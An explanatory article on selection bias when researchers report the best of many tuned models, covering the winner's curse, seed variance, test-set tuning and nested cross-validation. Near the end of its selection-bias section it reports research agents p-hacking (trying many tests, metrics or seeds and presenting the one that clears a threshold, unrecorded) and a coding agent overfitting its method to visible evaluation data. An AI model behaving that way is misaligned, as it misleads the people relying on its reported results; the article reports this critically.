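# Reporting the best of many tuned models as a reproducibility problem in machine learning research

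## What a tuned result claims and what it means to replicate it

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers judge a new method mostly by experiment. They use the method to train a model, measure its performance on a standard dataset, and report the score next to that of a baseline, the existing method that the new one should improve on. Before that final measurement, they usually train many versions of the model under different settings and keep the best, and the results table shows only that version's score.

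The advantage often shrinks or disappears when someone else repeats the work. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite more than a dozen papers that found this. In one of them, Melis and colleagues (2018) properly regularized the LSTM, a language network design then two decades old, to keep it from memorizing its training data, and found that it outperformed newer designs. Several things can go wrong between the raw data and the published score, each usually at a particular step, so it helps to follow one number through the process.

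### From a dataset to a printed score

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied the usual procedure by running it 1,200 times, training 36,000 models in total. One of their five benchmarks was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

Researchers first split the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The validation set (language researchers often say "development set") stays out of training, and researchers use it to choose between versions of the model. The test set stays out of both training and choosing, and researchers use it only to estimate the final score.

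Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, so somebody has to choose them beforehand. On CIFAR-10, Fregonara and colleagues varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the weight decay (a pull towards small weights) and the number of training steps, among others. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and the search space is the set of configurations that the search may visit. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a tuning guide for practitioners, treats a best value close to the edge of its range as a sign that the range is too narrow. The guide also points out that good learning rates for two training algorithms can differ by several orders of magnitude. When they do, copying the range from one algorithm to the other puts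 the second at a disadvantage.

In a trial, researchers train a model with one configuration and score it once. Fregonara and colleagues set their tuning budget at 30 randomly drawn configurations per run; others measure the budget in computing time. Researchers can also search by stepping through a fixed grid, letting an algorithm choose each configuration based on earlier results, or adjusting the settings by hand. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, rate manual search as the least reproducible of these methods because different people make different decisions.

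Every trial also depends on a seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed changes the score. The run-to-run standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary when researchers repeat the same procedure with different random choices. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) therefore treat a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable that depends on the data split, the seed and the hyperparameter search. Fregonara and colleagues include the seed in the search space alongside the learning rate, as Card and colleagues also allow, so a "best configuration" can rank first because of a lucky seed.

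Last, the researchers pick the configuration with the highest validation score, measure its model on the test set and report the result. Some first retrain the model on the training and validation data together. If A(λ, D) is the accuracy on data D of a model trained with configuration λ, the search returns λ*, the configuration among the 30 with the highest A(λ, validation), and the table shows A(λ*, test). The researchers usually report nothing about the other 29 models.

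### What the number can support

If a table reports 81% accuracy, the narrowest claim it can support is that this trained model, with exactly these weights, got 81% of the test set right. Barring a bug, that claim is true. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the conditions for inferring the model's accuracy on new data of the same kind: the test examples must be independent of the model and drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

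A broader claim is that models trained with this configuration score 81% on average. One trained model cannot establish that. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, trained eight types of network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ranked them by test accuracy. When they repeated this with new seeds, the ranking changed a good deal from one trial to the next. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, the ranking was much steadier. Researchers can't tell how stable their own ranking is without training the same networks several times.

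Most authors, though, want to claim something about the method, namely that it beats another method when both are tuned with the same budget of B trials. They tend to leave out the budget, and without it the claim may be neither true nor false. Card and colleagues gave 50 random trials each to logistic regression and a small neural network on the task of grading the sentiment of sentences. They compared the expected best score, which is the average of the highest validation score that a given number of random trials would produce. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher one with larger budgets.

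*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) gives an example in which a claim about a model differs from a claim about the method that produced it. Method A produces two models that both score 78% on the validation set. Their true accuracies, measured on all the data one could ever collect, are 80% and 76%, but the finite validation set happened to understate the first and overstate the second. On the test set they score 81% and 75%. The rival method B scores 79%, so one of A's models beats it and the other does not.

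Suppose tuning produces two models from method A with tied validation scores, one scoring 81% on the test set and the other 75%, while method B always scores 79%. Researchers who choose by validation score are equally likely to keep either A model. If they keep the better one, they report that A wins, 81% to 79%. If they keep the other, A loses by four points. A's expected score is 78%, a point below B's, so "this model scores 81%" is true of the better model, but "method A, tuned this way, beats method B" is false. Reimers and Gurevych give two formal definitions of "beats", either a higher expected test score or a better than even chance that a model from A outscores one from B. A meets neither definition, though it only just fails the second because its chance is exactly even.

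They also checked how often this happens with real networks. They trained one design for labelling words in text, with one set of hyperparameters, 100,000 times for each of seven labelling tasks, changing only the random numbers. They split the models randomly into two groups and treated the groups as different methods. From each group they took 50 models, kept the one with the highest validation score, and compared the two selected models on the test set with a standard significance test. They repeated this 1,000 times per task. Because the methods were identical, there should be a significant difference in at most 5% of comparisons. There was one in about 22% of comparisons on English named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations), and the rate ranged from 9% to 29% across the seven tasks. Drawing more models per group lowered the rate on the named entity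 task, but only up to about 40 or 50 models.

The significance test correctly found that one winning model was better than the other, but this did not show that its method was better. When Reimers and Gurevych instead compared the average scores of 25 runs per group, false positives fell to about 5%, the expected rate. Their experiment varied only the seed and used networks that are now old, but they argue that slightly different hyperparameters would cause the same problem, even for methods with no randomness in training. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that benchmark scores can also support conclusions about algorithms and hyperparameter settings. That seems right only if the scores come from a good number of models per method, not just the best one from each.

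### The same digits or the same conclusion

Since a printed score can be used to make such different claims, it matters which of them somebody has confirmed when they say that a result "reproduces". Researchers use the word inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that describe themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found eight different topics among them. Of these papers, 12.9% were about repeatability, which is whether the original authors can get their own results again from their own code and data. Another 16.8% were about reproducibility, which is whether a different team can do so with the original code and data, and 15.8% were about replicability, which is whether a different team with different code or data gets the same or compatible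 results. The largest share, 19.8%, dealt with what Raff and colleagues call model selection, which is how to decide reliably which of two or more models is better.

The first three terms follow the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, as quoted in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025). These definitions depend on whether the second team reuses the original team's materials or develops its own. Many researchers use the words differently. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), people in deep learning mostly mean that a repeated experiment achieves the same metrics. In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023) use "reproducibility" to mean that independent investigators, working from the original documentation, draw the same conclusions.

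For a comparison between tuned methods, the useful definition of replication is the one that Card and colleagues adopt from Gundersen and Kjensmo. A study is replicated when a second group, using its own implementation, reaches the same conclusion about which method performs better, even if the numbers differ. Gundersen and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known 1998 comparison in which a convolutional network (a type suited to images) beat a plainer one at reading handwritten digits. The 1998 study came without code, so anyone who repeats it must write both networks afresh and run them on a different machine. The error rates will differ, but the result is replicated if the convolutional network still wins by a significant margin.

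Insisting on identical numbers can even hinder replication. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent describe a researcher who compares several networks, retrains them later, and finds that a different one is now the best, because nobody had fixed the seed. Fixing the seed, the usual remedy, reproduces the same numbers every time, but the conclusion then holds for that one seed, and the researcher has hidden the variation that should have raised doubts about the ranking. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about random search. Anyone with the original code and seed can regenerate the search exactly, but its higher variance may make the finding harder to replicate.

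A replication can also reach a paper's conclusions without matching its numbers. In a social science study, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two AI coding agents tried to recover 72 published estimates from an older paper, given varying amounts of information. With the older paper's code, they matched every estimate exactly. Without it, they still reached the paper's qualitative conclusions, but one agent exactly matched under 1% of the estimates on average and the other at best 39%.

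Rerunning is also much easier than rebuilding. *RECLAIM* (2026) measured how often AI agents could reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. The strongest agent overall succeeded with 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code (another agent managed 15% there). A failure may reflect the agent's limits, so it does not show that the paper is wrong. An agent that downloads the released weights and obtains the published score has confirmed the claim about that one trained model, but has not tested whether the method would win again after fresh tuning.

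So a result can pass every rerun and still fail to replicate, and some common habits make that more likely. When authors train many models and report the highest score, that score tends to overstate the model's true performance because they picked it for being high. The size of this overstatement is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. In test-tuning, authors choose configurations by their scores on the same test set that they then report. Fregonara and colleagues trace this practice in the published procedures of well-known systems, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa. In unequal tuning, the new method gets a larger tuning budget than the baseline. The opportunity for this is common because, as Herrmann and colleagues observe, most comparisons appear in papers that introduce one of the competing methods. Some authors also report their best run without an average or a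 standard deviation across runs, so readers cannot tell a real gain from the ordinary spread between seeds. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) counts this missing variance among the barriers to reproducibility.

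## How far the best of many runs overstates the truth

Researchers can estimate selection bias before anyone repeats their work, using the number of trials they ran and the noise in each score. The simplest case is a search in which all the models are equally good.

### Twenty equal trials

Suppose that k configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that each measured score is 80 plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. A score picked at random would be 80 on average. Since the scores differ only in their errors, the highest score is the one with the largest error, so it is too high on average.

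To find the average size of that error, measure errors in units of s. The chance that one error falls below x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all k errors fall below x is Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and averaging x over that density gives

m(k) = ∫ x · k · Φ(x)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) has the general version, which also covers the second-best draw, the third-best and so on. A computer evaluates the integral easily: m(k) is about 1.16 for 5 trials, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by m(k) × s on average.

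With s = 0.5 points and 20 trials, the expected overstatement is 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 points. A team whose configurations all truly score 80% will report about 80.9%. If their baseline is just as good but they ran it only once, the new method will appear almost a point better. Most of the overstatement comes from the first few trials. The best of 5 already overstates by 0.58 points, and going from 20 trials to 100 adds only another 0.32. The common approximation m(k) ≈ √(2 ln k) is inaccurate for small searches. As Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, it gives 1.67 for four trials, while the correct value is 1.03.

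Real errors need not follow a normal distribution. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves a limit on the average overstatement when errors are independent but can have any distribution. For 20 trials whose errors have standard deviation s, the limit is about 3.1s, compared with an average of 1.87s for normal errors.

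Even a single trial can produce selection bias if researchers report it only when it shows an improvement. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that truly lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is right on average, but when the change looks like an improvement, the measured effect overstates the true one by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

### Splitting the winner's lead into quality and luck

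In a real search some configurations are better than others. Let their true accuracies vary around the average with standard deviation t. The scores then vary for two reasons, with total variance s² + t², and the winner leads the average trial by m(k) × √(s² + t²). When both kinds of variation are normal, the expected share of that lead that comes from real quality is t²/(s² + t²). Luck's share is s²/(s² + t²). Multiplying the lead by luck's share gives the overstatement:

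m(k) × s² / √(s² + t²).

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of a score's "reliability", the share of its variance that comes from differences in true quality. Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic to predict how much of selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

If true scores have a standard deviation of t = 1 point across trials and noise has a standard deviation of s = 0.5 points, luck accounts for 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of the variance in measured scores. The best of 20 trials is then expected to score 2.09 points above the average trial, of which 1.67 are real and 0.42 are luck. This overstatement is less than half the 0.93 points expected when all trials are equally good, because real differences now have more influence on which trial scores highest.

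| Trials | Overstatement if all are equally good (s = 0.5) | Winner's lead if they differ (s = 0.5, t = 1) | Real part of the lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |

So a longer search finds better configurations and also overstates them more. The size of the effect is hard to judge, and even specialists have got it wrong. In a correction to their earlier paper "The Optimizer's Curse", Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had made their original figures too small. For a choice between three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, the winner's estimate overstates its value by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 originally reported. At that spacing, the option with the highest estimate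 is still the best one 73% of the time.

The formula assumes that every score is equally noisy. If some are noisier, picking the maximum favours them. *Decision System Engineering* illustrates this with ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if researchers averaged one of ten equally good configurations over very many runs and ran the others once, the averaged one would almost never have the highest score.

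### Errors that the trials have in common

So far we have assumed that each trial's error is independent. In practice researchers score all their configurations on the same validation set, and if that set contains many hard photographs, every score drops. Each error therefore has a part that all trials share and a separate part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which trial wins, and it averages zero across validation sets. Only the separate part produces a winner's curse. If the errors of any two trials have correlation r, the separate part has standard deviation s√(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the expected overstatement from 20 equal trials falls from 0.93 points to 0.66.

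Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much sharing test questions reduces the overstatement. They ran one language model in eight configurations, which differed in the prompt and in how randomly the model chose its words. They compared scoring all eight on the same 64 questions with giving each its own 8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the reported best exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 points with shared questions and by 18.9 points with separate ones. Across all their comparisons, including some with small image and medical datasets, sharing cut the overstatement by a median factor of 4.9. Part of that reduction comes from testing each configuration on eight times as many questions rather than from correlation, but sharing is clearly the better design.

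The overstatement can also grow when earlier scores guide the choice of the next configuration, which the formula for m(k) assumes doesn't happen. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. The agent saw the prediction error on six models and could revise its method as often as it liked. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

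Hu and Tang found something similar when they let language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions reused in every round. After many rounds, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

### Ten thousand seeds

In the best-known demonstration of selection by luck, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, changing nothing else. Each run took 30 seconds. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard writes that computer vision researchers widely consider a gap of that size, 1.82 points, significant enough to argue for publication at a selective conference.

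Picard also trained 500 networks for longer and fine-tuned three networks with 50 seeds each on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These results provide a check on the expected-maximum formula.

| Networks | Seeds | Average ± standard deviation | Best score predicted by the formula | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 90.91 | 90.83 |
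| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 91.31 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.70 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 75.33 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised transformer | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 77.08 | 77.09 |

The formula is never off by more than a tenth of a point. Picard notes that the CIFAR-10 networks were about as accurate as the best of 2016, and that the ImageNet runs of each network all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably understate the spread. Hardly anyone tries 10,000 seeds on purpose. Picking the best of 20 seeds would raise the same CIFAR-10 network's score by about 0.43 points. Picard suspects that the field does a larger search without meaning to, because every small change to a model also reshuffles its random numbers, and reviewers favour the high scores among the more than 10,000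 papers that the main computer vision conferences receive each year. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Picard also concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". Jordan (2023) tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and found almost no sign of it. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times, then split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 photographs. If some seeds produce better networks, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. But the quarter of runs with the highest scores on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

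Jordan's estimates let us separate quality from luck for this network. Test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but the accuracy the networks would have on unlimited new photographs varied by only 0.033. Luck therefore accounts for about 95% of the variance in test accuracy. A researcher who kept the best of 20 seeds would report a gain of 0.28 points, of which little more than 0.01 would be real.

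Sometimes runs do differ in true error. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a task of recognizing paraphrases. For the smaller model, the spread between runs was again nearly all luck. For the larger one, the standard deviation was 2.24 points for test error and 2.08 for true error, so about 86% of the variance came from real differences between runs. Training the larger model was unstable, and some runs turned out worse than others. Real differences also appeared when training was too short, or when the test data was of a different kind from the training data.

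### If people will use the best model, why not report it?

People who download a trained model get that particular model, and they don't care how its siblings scored. The authors may therefore feel entitled to publish the best one, with its score. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, takes a related position, that researchers should optimize the seed as they would any other hyperparameter, such as the learning rate. (What Bethard objects to is fixing one seed for the sake of "replicability", or varying only the seed to get a distribution of scores for a comparison. More than half of 85 language-processing papers did something risky of this kind.)

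Picking the trial with the highest score is a sound way to choose a model. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the trials, that trial also has the highest expected quality. In the example with t = 1 and s = 0.5, the best of 20 really is 1.67 points better than the average trial. Picking the best trial gains almost nothing with Jordan's image networks, though it does no harm beyond the extra training, and it is well worth doing with the larger BERT.

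The defence does not justify the reported score. If the average trial in the example has a true accuracy of 80%, the authors will report 82.1% and users will get 81.7%. Users get the best model the authors could identify, but it is still less accurate than reported. Similarly, when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the scores rose but the ranking hardly changed. The defence also fails for claims about the method, because even the real gain from a good run of the larger BERT is only noise when judging the method.

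One remedy is to shrink the winner's measured lead by multiplying it by the estimated share that is real. Hu and Tang tried this with their instruction-writing models. When 16 questions were used to choose between rewrites, the winner's true lead over the other rewrites was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and the task. In one run, they estimated the real share from the search's own scores. The average lead was off by 5 points before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the truth after. The correction works on average, but an estimate from a single run is too rough to rely on for one particular winner. Measuring the winner again on data not used to choose it is simpler and needs no model of the noise.

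### Screening, then confirming

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, did this three times while trying to improve a small coding agent that repairs faults in public software projects. Each attempt began with a screen. The unchanged agent and several variants worked through the same 48 tasks twice, and the variant that solved the most became the candidate. Nguyen then fixed a rule for success in advance and ran the candidate and the unchanged agent on tasks that no screen had used. The candidate had to gain at least 3.45 percentage points, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. (The p-value is the probability of a gain at least that large if there were no real difference.)

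| Attempt | Variants screened | Leader's gain in the screen | Gain to expect if all variants were equal | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6.2 | 2.4 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 | 1.2 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | +5.2 | 1.2 | +4.10 |

None of the three passed. The fourth column uses the expected-maximum calculation again. Nguyen estimated the noise in one variant's score in a screen at 2.1 points, so the expected maximum is 1.16 × 2.1 = 2.4 points. A screen of equal variants would produce a lead as large as the first or the third about one time in ten, which is only somewhat unusual.

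All five variants beat the unchanged agent in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all five were compared with the same baseline result. The unchanged agent solved 19 of 96 runs in that screen, and 21 and 20 in the two later ones. If a baseline score is low by chance, every variant's lead over it is too large.

The third candidate is harder to judge. It kept most of its lead and gained more than the rule required, but its p-value was 0.04 and it was not confirmed. It may well still be an improvement, because Nguyen had estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time. Settling the question would take new tasks, since Nguyen built the candidate after seeing the result of the second attempt and tested it on the same 128 tasks. Larger screens would not save runs. Nguyen estimates that ranking the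 variants reliably would take about 830 runs each, more than a confirmation takes, whereas these screens used 96.

### Choosing the dataset or the metric

The same reasoning applies when authors choose which datasets to report. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider a reporter who compares a new method with an old one on many datasets and publishes only the favourable results. If the methods are equally good, a reporter who tests 20 datasets and publishes one has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one "significant" win at the 5% level.

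Requiring researchers to report more datasets can make false claims easier. Suppose the gain on each dataset is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher publishes the best 10 of 30. Their average gain will be about 1.06. A standard test on 10 datasets treats any average above 0.52 as significant, but that threshold is valid only if the datasets were chosen without looking at the results. As the number of datasets grows, the threshold keeps falling while the average of the best third hardly changes. Komiyama and Maehara prove that a researcher who can leave out somewhat more than half of the datasets will, given enough datasets, be able to claim a gain that doesn't exist.

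Komiyama and Maehara propose a "post-reporting" check to detect selected results. The reporter publishes in the usual way, except that the test must show a gain above some minimum size. An inspector then draws other datasets at random from the same population, runs both methods on them, and compares the average gain with the published one. If the published average is too high for the two sets of gains to share a mean, the inspector concludes that the reporter selected the results. Correcting the p-value for the selection would require readers to know how many datasets the reporter tried, and the correction is so severe that it hides many real improvements.

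One test compared two standard methods on 66 real datasets: logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The trees were better on average. A reporter who published only the results from the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression could claim the opposite with a p-value of 0.0026. An inspector who drew five datasets at random caught this in 959 of 1,000 trials.

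That was an extreme case of cherry-picking, and the check is weaker against milder ones. With five datasets on each side, the published average has to exceed the inspector's by about one standard deviation of the gains for the test to detect a difference. The inspector also has to know which population the datasets came from. That was easy with a list of 66, but a claim that a method suits "image classification" leaves the population vague. The check has a great advantage over correcting the p-value, though, because the inspector doesn't need to know how many results the reporter threw away.

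Researchers can also overstate a result by choosing among metrics. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists several choices that can bend a result, including selecting tasks on which the model does as expected, and computing many measures (such as accuracy, win rate and a grader's marks) but reporting only the best. Different metrics computed from the same outputs usually agree closely, so choosing between them inflates the reported score less than choosing between independent results. If five equally noisy metrics have a correlation of 0.8, the best of them overstates by about 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for five independent ones. But researchers can combine these choices, and picking the best combination of metric, dataset and seed is a much larger search than picking the best of any one alone.

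Software that runs experiments by itself can do such searches in bulk. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, counts it as p-hacking when an agent tries many tests, metrics or seeds and presents the one that clears a threshold, whether or not the agent thinks of it that way. The typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded, so nobody can later work out k, the number it tried.

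## Keeping the test data out of tuning

The test set protects against the winner's curse only if it plays no part in choosing the winner. Researchers therefore set the test data aside before they start, do all their tuning on the validation set, score the winner once on the test set and report the result, whatever it is. Chance features of the test set then cannot affect the choice, so the search cannot inflate the test score.

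The test set should be used only once. Suppose a team dislikes its test score, lowers the learning rate, scores the new model on the test set too and reports the better result. The team has now used the test set to choose between two configurations, which makes it a second validation set and leaves no untouched data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, state the general rule that tuning is part of training, so anyone who trains a model on a new sample of data should also tune it from scratch, using only that sample.

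### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

When there are only a few dozen examples, setting aside both a validation set and a test set leaves little data for training, so researchers usually use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five equal parts called folds, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used once for scoring. The average of the five scores estimates how well the method does on new data. To tune, they compute this average for each configuration and keep the best. If they then report that configuration's average as its expected accuracy, they report the highest of many noisy scores.

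Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how misleading it can be to report the same cross-validated error that was used for tuning. They simulated gene measurements for 40 patients, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 genes per patient and no real difference between the classes, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. They tuned a classifier by cross-validation on each of at least 1,000 simulated datasets, and the tuned classifier's cross-validated error averaged 37.8%. In 18.5% of the datasets it was below 30%, which would look like a real discovery. On 20,000 new simulated patients, the error was 50%.

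Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias by repeating the whole search inside each round:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the rest into five inner folds, and use them to compute a cross-validated score for every configuration.
3. Pick the configuration with the best score and train it on everything except the outer fold.
4. Score that model on the outer fold.
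5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

In nested cross-validation, each outer round may pick a different configuration, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including tuning, rather than any single configuration. To get a model to use, researchers tune once more with ordinary cross-validation on all the data. With 30 configurations and five folds, ordinary cross-validation takes 150 training runs (30 × 5). Nested cross-validation takes 755, because each of the five outer rounds needs 150 runs for the search and one to train the selected configuration.

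Varma and Simon set aside one patient at a time in the outer loop. The nested error estimate averaged 54.2% on the data without a signal, much closer to the true 50%. In a second simulation, with real differences in ten genes, it averaged 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. They attributed the remaining excess to training on 39 patients instead of 40. That can't explain the first result, because a smaller sample does not make a classifier worse than chance. A more likely cause is that removing a patient leaves that patient's class one short, which biases the classifier slightly towards the other class.

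*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compares ordinary and nested cross-validation on 115 datasets. The two methods picked the same algorithm 71% of the time when choosing among the three strongest, and 62% of the time when choosing among all twelve. When the picks differed, they were about equally accurate on new data. Someone who only needs a good classifier for one problem can therefore usually skip the outer loop and its extra computing, provided the algorithms have few hyperparameters (those tested had between one and three).

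Wainer and Cawley warn that this does not extend to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm beats another. In their own comparison, for example, random forests ranked first on average across the datasets and gradient-boosted trees ranked third when they used the nested scores, but the two swapped places when they used the ordinary scores. Gradient-boosted trees had one more hyperparameter than random forests, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra tuning let the boosted trees fit more of the noise.

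### How test data gets into the choices

Test data usually leaks into tuning by accident, through habits that look like good practice. One is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, after each pass through the training data and keep the best one. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that stopping training early on a validation signal in effect chooses a model from among these checkpoints. If that signal is the test score, a run of 90 passes means choosing the best of 90 candidates on the test set. This inflates the reported score, though less than choosing from 90 separate models would, because the checkpoints' scores are closely correlated.

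The official test labels for ImageNet and for the language benchmark GLUE are not public, so researchers report scores on the public validation split instead. This does no harm if they tune on a separate validation set cut from the training data, but often they tune on the public split itself. For example, Fregonara and colleagues report that the official ImageNet example for the programming library PyTorch scores the network on the public split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint, and that the code released with three well-known image models (DeiT, BEiT and MAE) labels that split "test". BERT's developers searched for the configuration that did best on GLUE's validation split. For the smaller tasks they also restarted training several times and kept the best run, which amounts to choosing the seed on the data used for the final score.

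Test data can also leak before any model is trained. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which researchers used the whole dataset to pick the most informative genes before starting cross-validation, and got error rates near zero on data with no real difference between the classes. Cawley and Talbot describe a similar mistake, in which researchers tune hyperparameters on all the data in a "preliminary study", then split the data repeatedly and test with those settings. On each of 13 small datasets, this made the average error of a classifier with only two hyperparameters look 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower.

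Cawley and Talbot also examined a shortcut that many papers using those 13 datasets had adopted. Each dataset came with up to 100 ready-made splits into training and test data. Instead of tuning on every split, researchers tuned on the first five, took the median value of each hyperparameter and used it throughout. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three similar classifiers properly on every split, they performed about equally well. When only one of them, kernel ridge regression, was tuned with the shortcut, it appeared significantly better than the other two. Part of the advantage arose because the median of five searches is steadier than the single search a user would run. The shortcut still lowered the error in a simulation with no overlap between tuning and test examples.

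Giving all the classifiers the same shortcut did not make the comparison fair either, because a shared bias can change a ranking if some methods benefit from it more than others. On five of the 13 datasets, the shortcut helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped a Gaussian process classifier, one of the two methods it was compared with. Cawley and Talbot also found that the shortcut inflated the results of unreliable tuning methods most, since those had the most to gain from averaging.

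### What test-tuning did to 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues tested whether modern networks behave the same way. They compared eight networks on each of five benchmarks: MNIST-1D, a simplified version of the handwritten-digits task; CIFAR-10; and three GLUE tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For the language tasks, they fine-tuned pretrained models.

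Each of the eight networks went through 30 runs per benchmark. Each run began with a new training set drawn with replacement from the pool of examples, which leaves out about 37% of the examples on average. The examples left out were split evenly into a validation set and a test set. A model was then trained with each of 30 random configurations and scored on both sets, for a total of 7,200 models per benchmark.

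From the same 30 models they picked two winners, the one with the best validation score (λ*val) and the one with the best test score (λ*test). The gap between them, both measured on the test set, is

Δ = A(λ*test, test) − A(λ*val, test).

The gap is how much a researcher gains in test score by using the test data to choose the model. It is never negative, because λ*test has the highest test score of all 30. It is zero when both rules pick the same model, which happened in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST-1D, but only 13% on MRPC. The table gives the average gap over the eight networks, in percentage points.

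| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Mean gap | Mean run-to-run standard deviation | Networks that move up if only they are test-tuned | Networks that move up if all are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
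| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The size of the test set explains most of the differences between rows. A score of 70% on 509 questions has a sampling error of about 2 points, while a score of 94% on 11,040 photographs has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. When the test score is less noisy, choosing the model with the best test score inflates the result less. The number of test examples is therefore the first thing to check when estimating the inflation in a test-tuned result.

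In 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark, the mean gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation. The exceptions were four networks on MRPC and one on RTE, where the gap reached 1.25 standard deviations. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test data inflates scores by no more than the ordinary variation between experiments.

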